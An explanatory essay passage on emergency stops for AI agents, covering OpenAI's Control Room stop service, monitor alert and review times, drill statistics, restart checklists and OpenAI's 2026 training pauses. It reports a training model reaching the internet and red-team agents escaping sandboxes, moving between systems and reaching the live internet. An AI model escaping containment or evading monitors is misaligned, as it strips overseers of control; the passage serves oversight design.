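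Each stage also needs its own measured time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a service OpenAI has for stopping its research models. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if staff or the monitor have stopped the task. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, all requests stop until it is working again.

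A 35-second stop is fast, but detection and review can take much longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up suspicious activity, and its staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether a severe alert is false. If both stages take the full time, the stop accounts for only around 1% of a response that lasts about an hour. OpenAI was much faster in September, when a model in training got onto the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. One incident doesn't establish a usual response time, though it is better evidence than a target.

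People also need to practise making the decision. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, RAND found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. An operator can reduce this problem by making the first steps the same whoever is responsible, such as blocking a stolen password.

### What a clean record proves

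Suppose a company runs *n* independent drills and none fails. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean drills, the bound is 3/300, or about 1%. The record doesn't show that the failure rate is well below 1%. If the company needs its emergency stop once a week, a 1% failure rate would mean a failed stop about every two years. Supporting a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean drills. A single failure in 300 drills raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

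These figures hold only if the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. A program that runs the same drill 300 times in one quiet afternoon will miss any fault that appears only under heavy traffic. It is better to vary the time of day, the load, the staff on duty and the kind of misbehaviour.

A change to the system weakens the inference even more. If the agent rewrote its tools after the 240th drill, the first 240 drills tested an earlier version of the system. They may still be informative if the change was small, but the formula doesn't measure how informative they are. Counting only the 60 drills since the change gives a bound of 5%. An agent that changes its own set-up every night may never complete enough drills in one state to support a useful bound.

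A change in the agent doesn't always affect every part of the chain. Suppose the bank's cutoff stayed the same through all 300 drills, but the behaviour the monitor has to recognise changed after the 240th. The company can then bound the cutoff's failure rate at 1%, the monitor's at 5%, and the whole chain's at their sum, 6%. Confidence falls to 90%, because either bound could be wrong. The fact that the stopping mechanism's test record remains valid when the agent changes is a practical reason to keep the mechanism simple and separate from the agent.

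### Restarting, and OpenAI's three pauses

After a trip, the people responsible for the work usually want it running again quickly. The agent should have no power to reset the trip, and someone who doesn't depend on its output should have to agree. Before they allow a restart, they should be able to answer a few questions:

- What caused the trip? If nobody knows, the system should return only with fewer permissions.
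- Have staff cancelled the agent's access and outstanding instructions, and removed any bad entries from its memory?
- Does the repair work when they replay the incident?
- Has the whole chain passed a new drill since the repair?

A staged restart also limits the damage if one of the answers is wrong. Restarting one refund agent instead of ten cuts the maximum loss in the 90 seconds before a trip takes effect from $18,000 to $1,800.

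OpenAI went through this process several times in 2026. The Hugging Face incident led to the first pause, in July.

| Pause | What stopped | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet | A more limited and secure way to run code, then a check of each workload |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Stronger isolation, attacks by testers and wider monitoring |
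| September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Training without internet access, repairs after attack tests, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

The August measures also affected Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, many of those workloads had yet to move to more secure computers. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research first, which is sensible because that research helps show whether the rest can restart. The largest training run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

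OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after the 11-day September pause, and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before the restart, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the training environment. The agents used previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company says it fixed these weaknesses and that no easy way remained for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

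Those tests count in OpenAI's favour, since it looked hard for failures and found some before restarting. They also show that the repairs in July and August left serious gaps, so September's repairs may not have closed the last of them. Cutting training off from the internet is probably the more dependable improvement, because it doesn't require OpenAI to have found every flaw.

Outsiders have confirmed less. METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found in their earlier review. OpenAI wrote in November that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review restart decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so the company can decide when to involve either body. By contrast, a US nuclear plant that has exceeded a safety limit can't restart until the NRC agrees. The Kill Switch Act would not fully provide an equivalent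 check for AI, because it sets no conditions for ending a shutdown order and offers the company only an appeal.

Three days before the October restart, OpenAI proposed a more demanding standard for itself in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a complete argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is difficult to make a safety case as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Control Room already enforces part of the idea by requiring an approved safety justification for every task in which a model acts as an agent.

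Resetting a trip keeps the old setting. Raising the setting means accepting more risk or relying on better protection, so it needs the same calculation as the original. Suppose the refund agents trip at $30,000 on a busy but normal day, and the sales manager asks to raise the setting to $35,000. The hard limit is $50,000 and the allowance for measurement error is $2,000, which leaves $13,000 for refunds made after the trip begins. At $12,000 a minute, the company has to cut its response time from 90 seconds to 65. If a drill confirms the shorter time, whoever approved the original setting can approve the new one. If not, the change would mean accepting a larger possible loss, and only the people who set the $50,000 limit should be able to agree to that.
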